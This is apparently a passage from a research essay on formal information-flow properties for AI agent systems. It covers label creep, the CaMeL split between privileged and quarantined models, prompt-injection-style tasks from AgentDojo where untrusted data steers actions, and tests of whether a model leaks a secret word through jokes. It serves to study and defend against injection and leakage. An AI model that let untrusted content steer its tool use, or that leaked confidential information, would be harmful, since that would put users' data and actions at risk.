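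Labels can also spread until they block useful work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" without a language model. An agent that receives sensitive information stays marked as sensitive, and everything it passes on is marked too. With five agents and four sensitive tool calls out of 20, the share of calls that ended up marked was about 5 percentage points higher when all messages went through a central agent than when agents were connected directly. Direct connections, additional agents and keeping sensitive tools together all reduced the spread, but none prevented it. They conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels.

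### The program around the model

It makes sense to apply the predicates to the program that surrounds a model. In the integrity view, CaMeL's privileged model has no events in C, because it never receives untrusted data, and its quarantined model has no events in V, because it cannot use tools. BSD therefore holds for both, whatever their traces are, as it did for Mantel's Trojan horse. Only the interpreter handles both kinds of events, and it is ordinary deterministic code to which unwinding applies.

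The privileged model wrote the plan without seeing any untrusted data. If the tool calls depend only on that plan, their probabilities cannot depend on untrusted data either, so the sampler argument is not an obstacle.

This separation is essential because adding traces to a model can make BSD hold. If the whole agent were modeled as a component that may do anything, a proof of BSD would not necessarily cover every real agent, whereas a proof of an ordinary safety property would.

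One objection is that a useful interpreter often has to violate BSD. If a user asks the assistant to book a meeting whenever an email requests one, an untrusted email must be able to enable a booking. Over 40% of tasks in the banking and Slack parts of AgentDojo require the agent to choose its actions based on data it finds. One could put the quarantined model's yes-or-no answer in V and prove that untrusted data affects bookings only through this answer. The interpreter might then satisfy BSD, but the quarantined model would not, so the composition theorem would no longer cover the whole system.

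The predicates therefore suit the surrounding program best when the user's request determines the sequence of actions in advance. Pandey and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for confidentiality, generating each message from permitted information alone. A scheduler that isn't given the reason its user is busy can't reveal it, but also can't use it to choose a better time.

### The model itself

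The predicates are harder to defend as a description of the language model. They can hold even when a reader identifies the secret from a story, and testing cannot establish whether they hold.

One possible defence is that a language model is in some ways easier to analyse than other random systems. Anyone with its weights can compute the probability of a given reply with and without the secret, rather than estimate it by sampling. If the model may only answer yes or no, they can do this for every reply. But there is little reason to then reduce these probabilities to "possible" and "impossible", and the number of possible inputs remains enormous.

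A better defence of the predicates is that they separate questions that a test can easily confuse. When Holtzman and West asked for short jokes instead of stories, the second model could no longer tell which secret word the writer had, and they concluded that short jokes do not leak. However, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words and never wrote it without a secret. Someone who saw that joke could therefore guess that there was a secret, though not which one. BSD requires that the same joke could also appear without any secret, but the test compared only jokes written with different secrets. The prompt without a secret also differed in other ways, so only repeating the experiment with otherwise matching prompts would show whether the secret caused the change.
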